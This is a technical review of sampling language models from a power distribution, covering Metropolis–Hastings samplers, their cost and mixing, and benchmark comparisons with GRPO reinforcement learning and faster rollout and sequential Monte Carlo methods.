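Using the current model is also risky, because the target moves as training proceeds. For example, suppose the reward is log-probability, each round of training reaches its optimum, and the next round takes its reward from the new model, while the penalty still refers to the original p. The exponent on p goes from 1 to 1 + 1/β, then to 1 + 1/β + 1/β², and so on. If β is 1 or less, the exponent grows without limit, and the model ends up giving one response to each prompt.

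In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern with several rewards of this kind, including confidence and agreement with the majority answer. Accuracy rose and then fell with every method, and only the timing of the fall differed. They conclude that all these methods sharpen the model's initial distribution, which helps when the model's confidence correlates with correctness and hurts otherwise. The timing of the collapse depended more on the starting model than on the training settings. Shorter experiments may look more encouraging because they end before accuracy falls.

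Improvement also depends on the number of training problems. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, cites He and colleagues' finding that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer, but that with 512 or more the reward kept rising without real improvement. Ding attributes this to the parameters that all problems share. Training on majority votes pushes the model towards its most common answer to each problem, and with more problems each one gets a smaller part of the training. A bias that affects every problem, such as a preference for a certain number, is reinforced by training on all of them. With enough problems, the shared bias grows faster than the separate preferences settle, and in the extreme the model gives the same answer to everything. Simulations and a small network behaved this way, although the theory was poorly calibrated for the network. A power distribution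 treats each prompt separately and cannot carry an answer from one problem to another, so this kind of collapse isn't sharpening in that sense.

Models can also learn from their own majority answers without reinforcement learning. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) sample 32 solutions to each problem and pick one that reaches the most common answer. A frozen copy of the model is given this solution, and the model in training learns to match the copy's next-token probabilities without access to the solution. On 83 competition problems, this self-distillation raised accuracy from 66.0% to 76.5%, compared with 70.3% for reinforcement learning on the majority vote. Plain fine-tuning on solutions that reached the majority answer, which closely resembles Huang and colleagues' Best-of-N method, reached 66.5%. Self-distillation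 lowered accuracy on problems where the majority was confidently wrong.

Gkountouras and colleagues argue that this is more than sharpening, because the trained model solved problems that the original had failed in all 32 attempts, and because its majority vote became more accurate on some benchmarks. The failed attempts are weak evidence, since a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 72% chance of failing 32 times in a row. The more accurate majority vote is harder to explain if training only made the most common answers more common. But raising the probabilities of whole sequences to a power could still explain it, because that can change which final answer is most common.

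## How does MCMC draw from the power distribution?

Tomihari and Sato drew the power samples in their experiment with an algorithm that Karan and Du published in October 2025 and presented at ICLR 2026. The algorithm is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). It repeatedly proposes changes to a draft and accepts or rejects them by a rule which ensures that, in the long run, each text appears as often as its probability under the power distribution.

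### Doing without the normalising constant

The power distribution's normaliser is a sum over every text the model can write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and Karan and Du's limit of 3,072 tokens per answer, the number of possible texts has more than 14,000 digits. Computing p(text)^α for one given text, however, takes only a single pass of the model. For any two texts, the normaliser cancels:

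power probability of text 1 / power probability of text 2 = (p(text 1) / p(text 2))^α

The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which goes back to a 1953 physics paper by Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues, needs only such ratios. At each step, the program draws a candidate from a proposal distribution q, which may depend on the current draft, and accepts it with probability

min(1, [p(candidate)^α × q(draft | candidate)] / [p(draft)^α × q(candidate | draft)])

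If the program rejects the candidate, it keeps the draft and counts it again as the result of that step. The q terms correct for texts that the proposal generates too often or too rarely.

The rule works because of a property called detailed balance. Suppose the fraction in the formula is 1/3 for a move from one text to another. For the reverse move it is 3, so the program always accepts. Once the drafts follow the power distribution, accepting the forward move only a third of the time makes the program move between the two texts equally often in each direction. Because this is true for every pair of texts, the distribution stays the same. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this holds for any choice of proposal, though the choice greatly affects how long the program takes to reach the power distribution.

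### Rewriting from a random cut

Karan and Du's proposal picks a position in the draft uniformly at random, keeps everything before it, and has a language model rewrite the rest. Depending on the position, this replaces anything from the last few words to the whole text.

To go back from the candidate to the draft, the program would have to pick the same cut and write the old ending. Both directions therefore involve the same probability of choosing the cut, and both texts share everything before it, so these terms cancel. Jiang, Theodoropoulos and Deng (2026), in *PreSTO*, write what remains in logarithms:

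log of the ratio = α × [log p(new ending) − log p(old ending)] + log q(old ending) − log q(new ending)

Every probability here is conditional on the shared beginning. The cut terms cancel only if both texts have the same length. If the program picks a cut uniformly from a 400-token draft and the candidate has 800 tokens, the reverse move has half the chance of picking that cut, so the exact ratio needs an extra factor of 1/2. Zhou and colleagues give a more general formula that allows any rule for choosing the cut and includes this factor.

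Any language model can write the new ending, as long as the program can calculate the probabilities. If the base model writes it at its ordinary temperature, q equals p and the ratio becomes (p(new ending) / p(old ending))^(α − 1). At α = 4, the program would accept an ending one-tenth as likely as the old one about once in 1,000 tries. Once the draft was fairly likely, the program would reject most ordinary samples. Karan and Du got their best results on reasoning tasks by sampling new endings at the lower temperature 1/α.

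### The rule for a cooled proposal

The earlier formula for cooling a whole sequence also gives the probability of writing an ending at temperature 1/α:

q(ending) = p(ending)^α / (product of Z_t over the ending)

Substituting this for both endings cancels p(new ending)^α and p(old ending)^α. For texts of equal length, this leaves

acceptance probability = min(1, product of Z_t over the new ending / product of Z_t over the old ending)

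The program has already drawn the new tokens with cooled probabilities, so it only has to correct for the normalisers. *Power-SMC* (2026) finds the same leftover factor in a different kind of sampler and notes that each Z_t depends on the prefix but not on the token drawn from it. At the cut, the old and new texts have the same prefix and so the same Z_t. If the program rewrites only the last token, the ratio is therefore 1 and the program always accepts the new text, which agrees with the earlier result that cooling is exact for the last token.

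The products of Z_t also supply the information about later text that cooling leaves out. Their average over all possible endings after a token, weighted by each ending's probability under the cooled model, is the sum of p(ending)^α, because the normalisers cancel. This sum is the continuation factor, so each candidate's product is a noisy estimate of it.

log Z_t is (1 − α) times the Rényi entropy of the next-token distribution, so the program is more likely to accept endings with lower total entropy. At α = 4, if a candidate's entropies add up to just 1 more than the draft's (using natural logarithms), the program accepts it only 5% of the time. Totals over hundreds of tokens can easily differ by much more than 1, which makes most decisions nearly certain. For Qwen3.5-9B, Jiang and colleagues found that 67% to 95% of acceptance probabilities were within one percentage point of 0% or 100%,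 depending on the set of questions.

### The two-branch example

In the earlier example, the model begins with A (probability 0.4), which has one completion, or B (0.6), which has three equally likely ones. At α = 2, Z₂ is 1 after A and 1/3 after B. Suppose the program cuts at the first token. Z₁ is the same for every text, so it cancels. The ratio for a move from B to A is then 1 / (1/3) = 3, and the program always accepts the move. The ratio from A to B is 1/3, so the program accepts that move a third of the time. Moves among B1, B2 and B3 have a ratio of 1.

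The cooled proposal chooses A 30.8% of the time and B 69.2%. From a text that starts with B, a cut at the first token leads to A with probability 0.308, since the move is always accepted. From a text that starts with A, it leads to B with probability 0.692 × 1/3 = 0.231, where 1/3 is the acceptance probability. Moves in the two directions are equally frequent when A is 0.308 / 0.231 = 1.33 times as common as B. A's share is then 57.1%, the same as under the power distribution.

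Half of all cuts fall on the second token and cannot change the branch. If the program starts from a cooled sample, the chance that its text begins with A changes as follows:

| Steps | Chance of A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30.8% |
| 1 | 37.9% |
| 2 | 43.1% |
| 5 | 51.6% |
| 10 | 56.0% |
| limit | 57.1% |

### Building the text in blocks

The program could write a complete answer first and then revise it, but it might start from a very poor draft and would have to generate long endings from the outset. Karan and Du instead build the text in blocks:

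1. Write the first block with the cooled model.
2. Run a fixed number of Metropolis–Hastings steps on the text so far. The cut can fall anywhere, including in earlier blocks.
3. Extend the resulting text by another block and repeat, until the text ends or reaches the length limit.

The intermediate target in each round is the power distribution over texts of the current length. The next round starts from the result.

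Each intermediate target treats the text as if it ended after the blocks generated so far, which amounts to setting every later continuation factor to 1. It can therefore give some openings more probability than they have under the power distribution over complete texts. With one-token blocks in the A/B example, the first target would give A 30.8% and the second would give it 57.1%. The program can still replace an opening in later rounds, but only the steps in the last round target the power distribution over complete texts.

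### Settings and cost

For reasoning tasks, Karan and Du use α = 4, a proposal temperature of 1/4, blocks of 192 tokens and ten steps per block. With a limit of 3,072 tokens, an answer can have up to 16 blocks and therefore up to 160 candidates. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 general requests, a proposal temperature of 1/2 worked better. If α is still 4, the probabilities then cancel only partly, and the acceptance ratio keeps a factor of (p(new ending) / p(old ending))² alongside the normalisers.

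A random cut replaces half the current text on average. Adding this up over all blocks gives, approximately,

tokens generated / tokens in the answer = steps × length / (4 × block size)

The sampler's answers on MATH500 average 679 tokens. At that length, the approximation has it generating 10 × 679 / (4 × 192) = 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. This is an underestimate, because the approximation is accurate only for answers with many blocks, and a 679-token answer has four. Adding up the four rounds directly gives 960 + 1,920 + 2,880 + 3,840 = 9,600 tokens, or about 14 times the length of the answer. The multiple grows with length, and the formula gives 40 for an answer that reaches the token limit.

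The extra time also depends on the hardware and software. On LiveCodeBench with Qwen3.5-9B, Jiang and colleagues found that MCMC with ten steps took 6.5 times as long as drawing a single low-temperature sample, and with thirty steps it took 18.4 times as long. A program cannot simply run the steps in parallel, because each proposal depends on whether the previous candidate was accepted.

Karan and Du compare the compute their sampler uses with that of GRPO training. One pass of GRPO over a set of problems, with eight sampled answers each, generates about as much text as their sampler does on the same number of problems, and typical GRPO runs use more answers and more problems. However, training happens only once, so it uses less compute overall if the model answers enough questions.

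### Convergence and mixing time

In theory, the chain converges to the power distribution from any starting draft if it meets two conditions. It must be able to reach every text that has a positive probability (irreducibility), and it must not be limited to returning to texts at fixed intervals (aperiodicity). Zhou and colleagues show that the sampler meets both. A cut at the first token can lead to any text, provided that the proposal gives every possible ending some probability. The sampler can also propose the existing ending again, so the chain can stay at the same text for any number of steps. A proposal that discards unlikely tokens, as many text generators do, could break the first condition.

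But the guarantee only describes what happens as the number of steps goes to infinity. The mixing time is the number of steps needed to bring the probability of every event within some tolerance of its target, even from the worst possible start. In the A/B example, the mixing time is eight steps for a tolerance of 0.05, so ten steps are enough for this model, which can write only four texts.

Ten steps are far too few for the harder two-token model from Zhou and colleagues' proof, where A has a probability of 99% under the power distribution but 1% under cooling. Half the cuts fall on the second token, so reaching A from B takes about 200 steps on average. If the program starts from a cooled sample, ten steps raise the chance of A from 1% to only about 6%. The model is extreme, but it shows that ten steps can achieve very little even when the guarantee holds.

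In longer texts, cuts often fall in the wrong places. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a proof by induction and a proof by contradiction, which may both be likely under the power distribution. To switch between them, the program has to cut at or before the point where the two proofs diverge. They prove that, for an idealised model with a symmetrical tree of choices and no blocks, the mixing time with uniform cuts is at least proportional to the text's length divided by the position of the first choice. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also attributes slow mixing to uniform cuts. It argues that the power distribution differs from the base model mainly at a few uncertain positions, while most cuts fall where the next token is nearly determined.

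Suppose a 679-token proof makes an even choice between two methods at its tenth token. A cut placed uniformly at random resamples this choice 1.5% of the time. Even if the program accepts every candidate, it needs 156 steps to bring the chance of each method within 0.05 of one half. Building the proof in blocks helps, because cuts in the first round all fall within the first 192 tokens. But over all four rounds, only 1.1 of the 40 candidates resample the choice on average, and in about a third of runs none does. Nearly half of this resampling happens in the first round, when the program can compare only the first 192 tokens of each proof.

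Karan and Du acknowledge that MCMC can need exponentially many steps in large spaces such as the space of possible texts. They chose ten steps because accuracy on MATH500 rose up to that point and then levelled off. That plateau is a practical reason to stop, but it isn't evidence of convergence, since accuracy would also level off if the chain were stuck. Talwar and colleagues ran chains for 400 steps and found that they stagnated more around high-probability texts as α grew.

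## Does sampling a base model this way match reinforcement learning?

Ten steps per block are too few to guarantee a sample from the power distribution, but the sampler's answers may still be good. Karan and Du report that their sampler nearly matches GRPO on mathematics and beats it on programming. Later tests roughly confirm the mathematics result for the Qwen2.5 models that Karan and Du used. But with newer base models, harder problems and a stronger training run, the sampler falls well short of reinforcement learning.

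### The comparison with GRPO

Karan and Du tested two base models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and one instruction-tuned model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. They also trained a version of each with GRPO on the MATH training problems. Every method gave one final answer per question.

Besides MATH500, the comparison includes three benchmarks from outside the training domain. HumanEval has 164 handwritten programming problems, and a solution must pass all of its unit tests. GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. AlpacaEval 2.0 has general requests without checkable answers, so GPT-4-turbo compares each response with one of its own. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the tested model wins, adjusted for length. The other scores in the table are percentages of correct answers.

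| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 1.61 |
| cooled | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 2.09 |
| power-sampled | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 2.88 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 2.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.05 |
| cooled | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.29 |
| power-sampled | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.59 |
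| GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.62 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, ordinary | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 | 14.82 |
| cooled | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 | 18.15 |
| power-sampled | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 | 17.65 |
| GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 | 16.74 |

On MATH500, power sampling came within 3.7 points of GRPO for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and within 3.4 for Qwen2.5-7B. On HumanEval, it beat GRPO for all three models and gained 24.4, 29.3 and 51.9 points over ordinary sampling.

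Some of these leads amount to only a few questions. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, power sampling solved six more HumanEval problems than GRPO did, and GRPO answered two more GPQA questions. The AlpacaEval leads over GRPO are all below one point, which is about the sampling error expected from 805 requests. Oddly, the two Qwen models have identical ordinary scores on both HumanEval and GPQA. This could be a coincidence, but when Theodoropoulos and colleagues reran the comparison, the two models scored 30.5% and 20.7% on HumanEval.

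The largest lead over GRPO is 59.8 points, for Phi on HumanEval, but the GRPO-trained Phi is a weak baseline. Training lowered its HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4% and barely changed its score on MATH500, the benchmark closest to the training problems. In one failure that Karan and Du show, the task was to keep only the strings that begin with a given prefix, but the GRPO model's code checked for the prefix written twice. Phi had also already been instruction-tuned, so its results cannot show what a model can do before any post-training.

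The GRPO versions of the Qwen models improved at programming, although their training covered only mathematics. Power sampling scored higher than they did on HumanEval, which is evidence that it works across subjects without new training. The comparison doesn't include GRPO with unit tests as the reward, which a developer would use to improve a model's programming.

### Cooling as the baseline

Ordinary sampling at temperature 1 is a weak baseline for long answers. If each token has a 0.1% chance of ruining the answer, a 600-token answer goes wrong 45% of the time. Raising the next-token probabilities to the fourth power almost eliminates such tokens. Karan and Du's sampler also applies this cooling before it takes any Metropolis–Hastings steps, so cooling alone is the natural control for measuring what those steps add.

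For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, cooling alone accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained by power sampling. Sampling from whole sequences could explain the remaining 5.8 points. Across the three models and the three benchmarks with checkable answers, cooling accounts for 62.5% to 77% of the gain in eight of the nine cases. The exception is Phi on GPQA, where it accounts for 22%.

The baseline also affects how close power sampling seems to reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, power sampling achieves 87% of GRPO's gain over ordinary sampling, but only 61% of its gain over low-temperature sampling. The second figure is more informative, since anyone can lower the temperature with almost no extra computation.

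Other groups have repeated parts of the comparison. Theodoropoulos and colleagues ran Karan and Du's released code with five random seeds, adjusting its settings for each model. Results from Tomihari and Sato's distillation experiment can also be compared. The table gives percent accuracy on MATH500.

| Model | Source | Ordinary | Cooled | Power-sampled | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Karan and Du | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
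| | Theodoropoulos and colleagues | 51.6 | 72.7 | 76.7 | 77.3 |
| | Tomihari and Sato | 50.8 | 68.3 | 71.4 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Karan and Du | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | Theodoropoulos and colleagues | 43.0 | 63.8 | 69.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Karan and Du | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| | Theodoropoulos and colleagues | 37.9 | 41.1 | 38.2 | – |

Each time, both Qwen models gain a lot from cooling and a further 3 to 8 points from power sampling. In the rerun, GRPO's lead for Qwen2.5-Math-7B shrinks to 0.6 points, which is within the variation between seeds. Talwar and colleagues report no accuracy scores for the MCMC sampler, but they found that cooling alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's MATH500 accuracy from 39.0% to 63.1%. In their tests, the developer's instruction-tuned version reached 73.1% with ordinary sampling. No power-sampled score for the base model in the table is that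 high.

Theodoropoulos and colleagues did not replicate Phi's result on MATH500. Phi scored 38.2% with power sampling, lower than with cooling, whereas Karan and Du had reported 50.8% for power sampling. Theodoropoulos and colleagues propose a competing sampler, so they have some interest in power sampling scoring poorly, but their Qwen results agree well with the original. On GPQA, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 35.9% with both methods. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-7B scored 6.6% with power sampling and 15.1% with cooling.

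Lowering the next-token temperature cannot account for all of the gains from sharpening. *Sharpen Without Search* reports a test on deepseek-math-7b-rl, whose MATH500 accuracy stayed at 47.12% when the temperature was lowered. Training the model towards its power distribution raised accuracy by 4.38 points, although the 95% interval is wide (0.88 to 7.88).

### A test against stronger reinforcement learning

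Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on DAPO-Math-17k, a larger set of mathematics problems. They removed problems that also appear in the 2022 and 2023 AIME. Each training step used eight answers to each of 128 problems, so Qwen3-4B-Base had produced about 470,000 answers by the checkpoint they selected.

For power sampling, they kept Karan and Du's settings of 16 blocks, ten steps per block and α = 4, but raised the length limit from 3,072 to 8,192 tokens. For standard sampling, they used a temperature of 0.6 and excluded the least likely tokens, which together make up about 5% of the probability at each step. They averaged the results of standard and power sampling over eight runs and ran greedy decoding once. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

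| Benchmark and model | Greedy | Temperature 0.6 | Power-sampled | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.80 | 71.10 | 73.45 | 84.37 |
| MATH500, Qwen3-8B-Base | 74.60 | 75.98 | 78.53 | 89.26 |
| MATH500, Llama-3.2-3B | 46.80 | 46.15 | 49.65 | 59.27 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base | 16.67 | 10.00 | 9.58 | 23.13 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B-Base | 20.00 | 20.00 | 16.67 | 26.67 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Base | 13.33 | 9.58 | 13.75 | 22.92 |
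| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.33 | 20.83 | 20.42 | 26.25 |

On MATH500, power sampling scored 2.35 to 3.50 points higher than standard sampling. Reinforcement learning with GRPO scored 9.6 to 10.9 points higher than power sampling, so power sampling achieved only 18% to 27% of GRPO's gain.

Power sampling gave no consistent gain on AIME. It beat greedy decoding in one of the four cases, by 0.42 points, and lost by 2.9 to 7.1 points in the others. Each year has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes a greedy score by 3.3 points. But power sampling also showed no gain on the larger set of 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, where Qwen3-4B-Base scored 10.00% with both standard and power sampling, and 11.11% with greedy decoding.

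Power sampling also produced more incomplete or repetitive responses on AIME. The share without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. These failures explain only a small part of the gap to GRPO. On the 120 problems from all four years, Qwen3-4B-Base scored about 10.9% with power sampling, while GRPO scored 19.32%. If the additional responses without a final answer had been right as often as those with one, the power sampling score would have risen by about 1.4 points.

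Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict, from the base model's own probabilities, where the base and GRPO models would differ most, and used the power sampler to resample only at those positions. Accuracy on the 120 problems was 9.84%, compared with 10.00% for standard sampling. Yet letting the GRPO model choose the token at about 4% of positions recovered 90.5% of its gain, so the base model could continue well from the right tokens, but the power sampler did not find them.

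### Several attempts at each problem

Karan and Du also claim that their sampler keeps its answers more varied than reinforcement learning does. They plotted pass@k for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, HumanEval and GPQA. On MATH500, GRPO's curve flattened as k grew, while power sampling beat GRPO at every k above 1. Power sampling also beat the base model until their curves met at large k. The other two benchmarks showed broadly the same pattern, although on HumanEval GRPO stayed ahead of the base model until k reached 16. They suggest that programming problems accept many different solutions, so a loss of variety takes longer to show.

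Karan and Du used a different setting for HumanEval in this experiment, α = 1.67, because it did slightly better at small k. The curves also compare equal numbers of answers, not equal amounts of computation. By Karan and Du's estimate of token use, 16 power-sampled answers require about as many tokens as 141 ordinary ones. A base model given 141 attempts would be much further along its own pass@k curve.

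Zhang and colleagues found a small loss of coverage instead. With eight attempts per problem on MATH500, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 400 of the 500 problems with power sampling and 408 with standard sampling. It solved two problems only with power sampling and ten only with standard sampling. Power sampling's higher pass@1 therefore came mainly from solving the same problems more reliably. On AIME, with 16 attempts per problem, the version with the classifier solved 29 of 120 problems and standard sampling solved 36.

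Both findings could be right for their own models and settings. A baseline sampled at a slightly lower temperature makes fewer random errors than ordinary sampling, so it needs fewer attempts to find an answer the model can produce. This would reduce power sampling's advantage at small k.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of baseline. Karan and Du measured their gain of 25.2 points from temperature 1, while Zhang and colleagues measured their gain of 2.35 points from temperature 0.6. Karan and Du's gains on MATH500 are 3.0 to 7.8 points over cooled sampling, and those of Zhang and colleagues are 1.7 to 3.9 points over greedy decoding. The studies still disagree about the size of the benefit, but by much less.

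The GRPO runs also differed in how much they raised scores. On MATH500, Karan and Du's training added 9.5 and 11.2 points to the low-temperature scores of the two Qwen models. Zhang and colleagues' training added 12.5 to 14.7 points to the greedy scores, even though their Qwen models started higher. Power sampling therefore had a larger gap to close in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, and it also improved scores by less there.

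Training also made answers longer, whereas the power distribution has no comparable push towards length. Karan and Du's GRPO version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 671 tokens per answer on MATH500, against 600 for the base model. In Zhang and colleagues' run with Qwen3-4B-Base, the median length of a training answer grew from 521 to 3,917 tokens, and on AIME the trained model's answers averaged twice the length of the base model's. Some of the improvement during training came from learning to finish, as the share of training answers without a valid result fell from 40.8% to 2.7%.

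The origin of Karan and Du's GRPO implementation is another reason to think their GRPO models were easier to match. The implementation came from research by Rulin Shao and colleagues on spurious rewards, which, as Talwar and colleagues note, found that mathematical reasoning can improve even when the reward is only weakly, or negatively, correlated with correctness. If some of the Qwen2.5 gains arose this way, the training may have drawn out habits the models already had, and sharpening could plausibly do the same.

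Difficulty probably matters as well. A model that solves a tenth of the AIME problems often puts most of its probability on wrong answers, and sharpening then makes those answers more common. But sharpening can still raise scores on hard problems. In Theodoropoulos and colleagues' rerun, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 4.3% on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 with ordinary sampling, 11.0% with cooling and 15.7% with power sampling. Its GRPO version scored 13.3%. The difference between cooling and power sampling is only about three problems, which is weak evidence, but it is in the opposite direction from Zhang and colleagues' result.

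The longer answers may also have made the sampler less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues raised the length limit, they kept the number of blocks at 16, so each block grew from 192 to 512 tokens, but they still ran ten steps per block. Karan and Du had warned that larger blocks need more steps. Zhang and colleagues accordingly limit their conclusion to the configuration they tested, and more steps might have helped. No experiment has varied the baseline, the training run, the difficulty and the length separately, so how much each contributes is unknown.

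### Newer and larger models

Theodoropoulos and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. These appear to be the post-trained versions, since they score about 71% and 73% on AIME with ordinary sampling, while Qwen3-4B-Base scores about 10%. If so, the experiment tests whether power sampling helps after post-training. On MATH500, power sampling scored 1.6 and 2.4 points lower than cooling. On LiveCodeBench, it scored higher than cooling, with 55.1% against 44.8% for the 4B model and 53.5% against 48.4% for the 8B model. Further GRPO training reached 52.7% and 54.1%, so power sampling did about as well as more reinforcement learning on that benchmark.

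Their results for Qwen3.5-9B, a more recent reasoning model, are less favourable:

| Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy in percent | GPQA | AIME 2024 and 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.4 | 82.3 | 81.9 |
| Cooled | 81.8 | 84.3 | 82.4 |
| Power-sampled | 77.6 | 78.7 | 82.0 |

Power sampling lowered accuracy on two of the three benchmarks and barely changed it on the third. The cause may be its use of a single chain rather than the distribution it targets, since Theodoropoulos and colleagues' own sampler, which runs several chains and swaps drafts between them, beat ordinary sampling on all three benchmarks.

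A search in October 2026 found no test of power sampling on a model with more than 9 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the method could match reinforcement learning for a much larger base model.

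## What faster samplers exist, and how do they work?

Karan and Du's MCMC sampler is slow because its steps must run one after another and it discards most of the text it generates. In 2026, several groups proposed faster ways to sample from the power distribution. Some methods estimate the continuation factor directly or work on many drafts at once. Others keep MCMC but choose more carefully where to rewrite.

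### Why no sampler is fast for every model

Tomihari and Sato's optimal next-token rule would generate exact samples from left to right, but it requires the continuation factors. Zhou and colleagues call exact sampling intractable because the normaliser has exponentially many terms. The number of terms alone doesn't quite prove this, since the sum of the base model's probabilities has just as many terms and always equals 1.

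A model built around a logic puzzle gives a stronger argument. Suppose a formula has 50 yes/no variables, and exactly one setting of them makes it true. The model writes 50 random bits as a guess, then evaluates the formula in text deterministically. The text ends if the guess is right; otherwise the model adds 100 more random bits. Ordinary sampling finds the right setting about once in 10¹⁵ texts, and lowering the token temperature doesn't help because each random bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But at α = 2, the continuation factor is 1 after the right guess and 2⁻¹⁰⁰ after a wrong one. All the wrong guesses together have about 10⁻¹⁵ times the weight of the right one, so a sample from the power distribution almost always contains the solution.

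A sampler that was fast for every model of this kind would therefore solve satisfiability, which is NP-complete, and so every other problem in NP. Even a reasonably accurate approximate sampler would be enough, since a program can check each guess and try again. The argument works for any α above 1 if the model adds enough random bits. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method can solve every problem in NP. If they are right, no fast sampler can be accurate for every model, though ordinary text may be much easier than the worst case.

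### Estimating the continuation factor from rollouts

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, estimate the continuation factor by trying out some continuations. Since p^α = p × p^(α−1), the sum over continuations is an average under the base model:

C(a) = average of p(continuation | prefix, a)^(α−1) over ordinary samples of the continuation

The sampler takes the eight most likely candidates, writes eight trial continuations (rollouts) for each, and averages their powered probabilities. It multiplies each candidate's cooled weight by this estimate, then draws a candidate using the results. To save time, it looks ahead in blocks of 192 tokens and can stop a rollout before the text ends. It still targets the power distribution, but only approximates it, because it ignores unlikely candidates, leaves out text far ahead, and estimates the rest from a few samples.

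Each estimate is right on average, but the next-token probabilities are ratios of estimates, so they have a bias that shrinks as 1/M, where M is the number of rollouts. Ji and colleagues reduce this bias with the jackknife, a standard correction that recomputes the result with each rollout left out in turn. The remaining bias shrinks as 1/M². Without the correction, accuracy fell by an average of 4.29% across three models and three benchmarks.

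Even with the jackknife, the estimates can vary enormously. Suppose one continuation has probability 0.01, and about a million others have probability 10⁻⁶ each. At α = 4, the continuation factor is almost exactly 0.01⁴ = 10⁻⁸. Eight rollouts miss the likely continuation 92% of the time, and the estimate is then 10⁻¹⁸. If one rollout samples it, the estimate is 1.25 × 10⁻⁷, which is 12.5 times the true value.

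The reported accuracy is nevertheless good. For Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Ji and colleagues report scores above MCMC's by 0.2 and 1.0 points on MATH500, and by 13.4 and 3.1 points on HumanEval. The average time per MATH500 problem fell from 2.5 minutes to 0.22 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The smallest speed-up was 2.5 times, for DeepSeek-Math-7B on GPQA. In that test, the rollout sampler scored 36.4% and MCMC 34.5%, but cooling alone scored 43.0%.

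Ji and colleagues also tested a model with 32 billion parameters, a result missed by the October 2026 search for tests on models above 9 billion. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-32B scored 68.2% with cooling, 73.8% with MCMC and 74.8% with rollouts. Rollouts took 0.36 minutes per prompt, compared with 4.1 for MCMC. They did not test a GRPO version of the model, so it remains unknown whether power sampling matches reinforcement learning at this size. On HumanEval, the rollout sampler scored 79.3% and MCMC 56.7%. Two accurate samplers for the same distribution should score about the same, so unless the prompts or grading differed, at least one of them was far from the power distribution.

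### A weighted population of drafts

*Power-SMC* uses sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), which works on many drafts side by side. Each of its 64 drafts, called particles, has a weight that starts at 1. When the program adds a token from a proposal distribution q, it multiplies the draft's weight by

p(token | prefix)^α / q(token | prefix)

If q is the cooled distribution, this factor is Z_t, which is the same whichever token the program draws. *Power-SMC* proves that, among proposals that do not look ahead, only cooling at temperature 1/α has this property.

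In the earlier A/B example with α = 2, about 20 of the 64 drafts begin with A and 44 with B. Every draft gets a factor of 0.52 for the first token. For the second token, the A drafts get a factor of 1 and the B drafts get 1/3. The A drafts then have 57.1% of the total weight, which is their share under the power distribution. The program returns one draft, chosen with probability proportional to its weight.

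For long texts, a few drafts soon have almost all the weight. *Power-SMC* monitors this with the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, after scaling the weights to add up to 1. With 64 drafts, it is 64 when the weights are equal and 1 when a single draft has all the weight. In the A/B example it is about 48. The program checks it every 64 tokens and, if it has fallen below 32, resamples by copying heavy drafts, dropping light ones and resetting the weights to be equal. On average, only about 14 of the 64 drafts have any copies left afterwards.

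A population of drafts can help where a single chain gets stuck. In Zhou and colleagues' two-token model, where cooling rarely picks A, at least one of 64 cooled drafts begins with A 47% of the time. That draft then has nearly all the weight, so SMC returns A about as often, compared with 6% for ten MCMC steps and a target of 99%.

The weights reflect only the text so far, so in longer texts the program may drop a good opening before its advantage shows. *Power-SMC* reduces this risk by raising the exponent gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens, with a correction that leaves the final target unchanged. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, this gradual increase raised accuracy from 74.0% to 76.2%. Turning off resampling lowered accuracy to 72.6%.

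*Power-SMC* beats MCMC in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and the three exceptions are all on GPQA. For Qwen2.5-7B, it reports speed-ups of 7 to 40 times across four benchmarks. On MATH500, the speed-up was 17.6 times for that model but only 5.1 times for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct.

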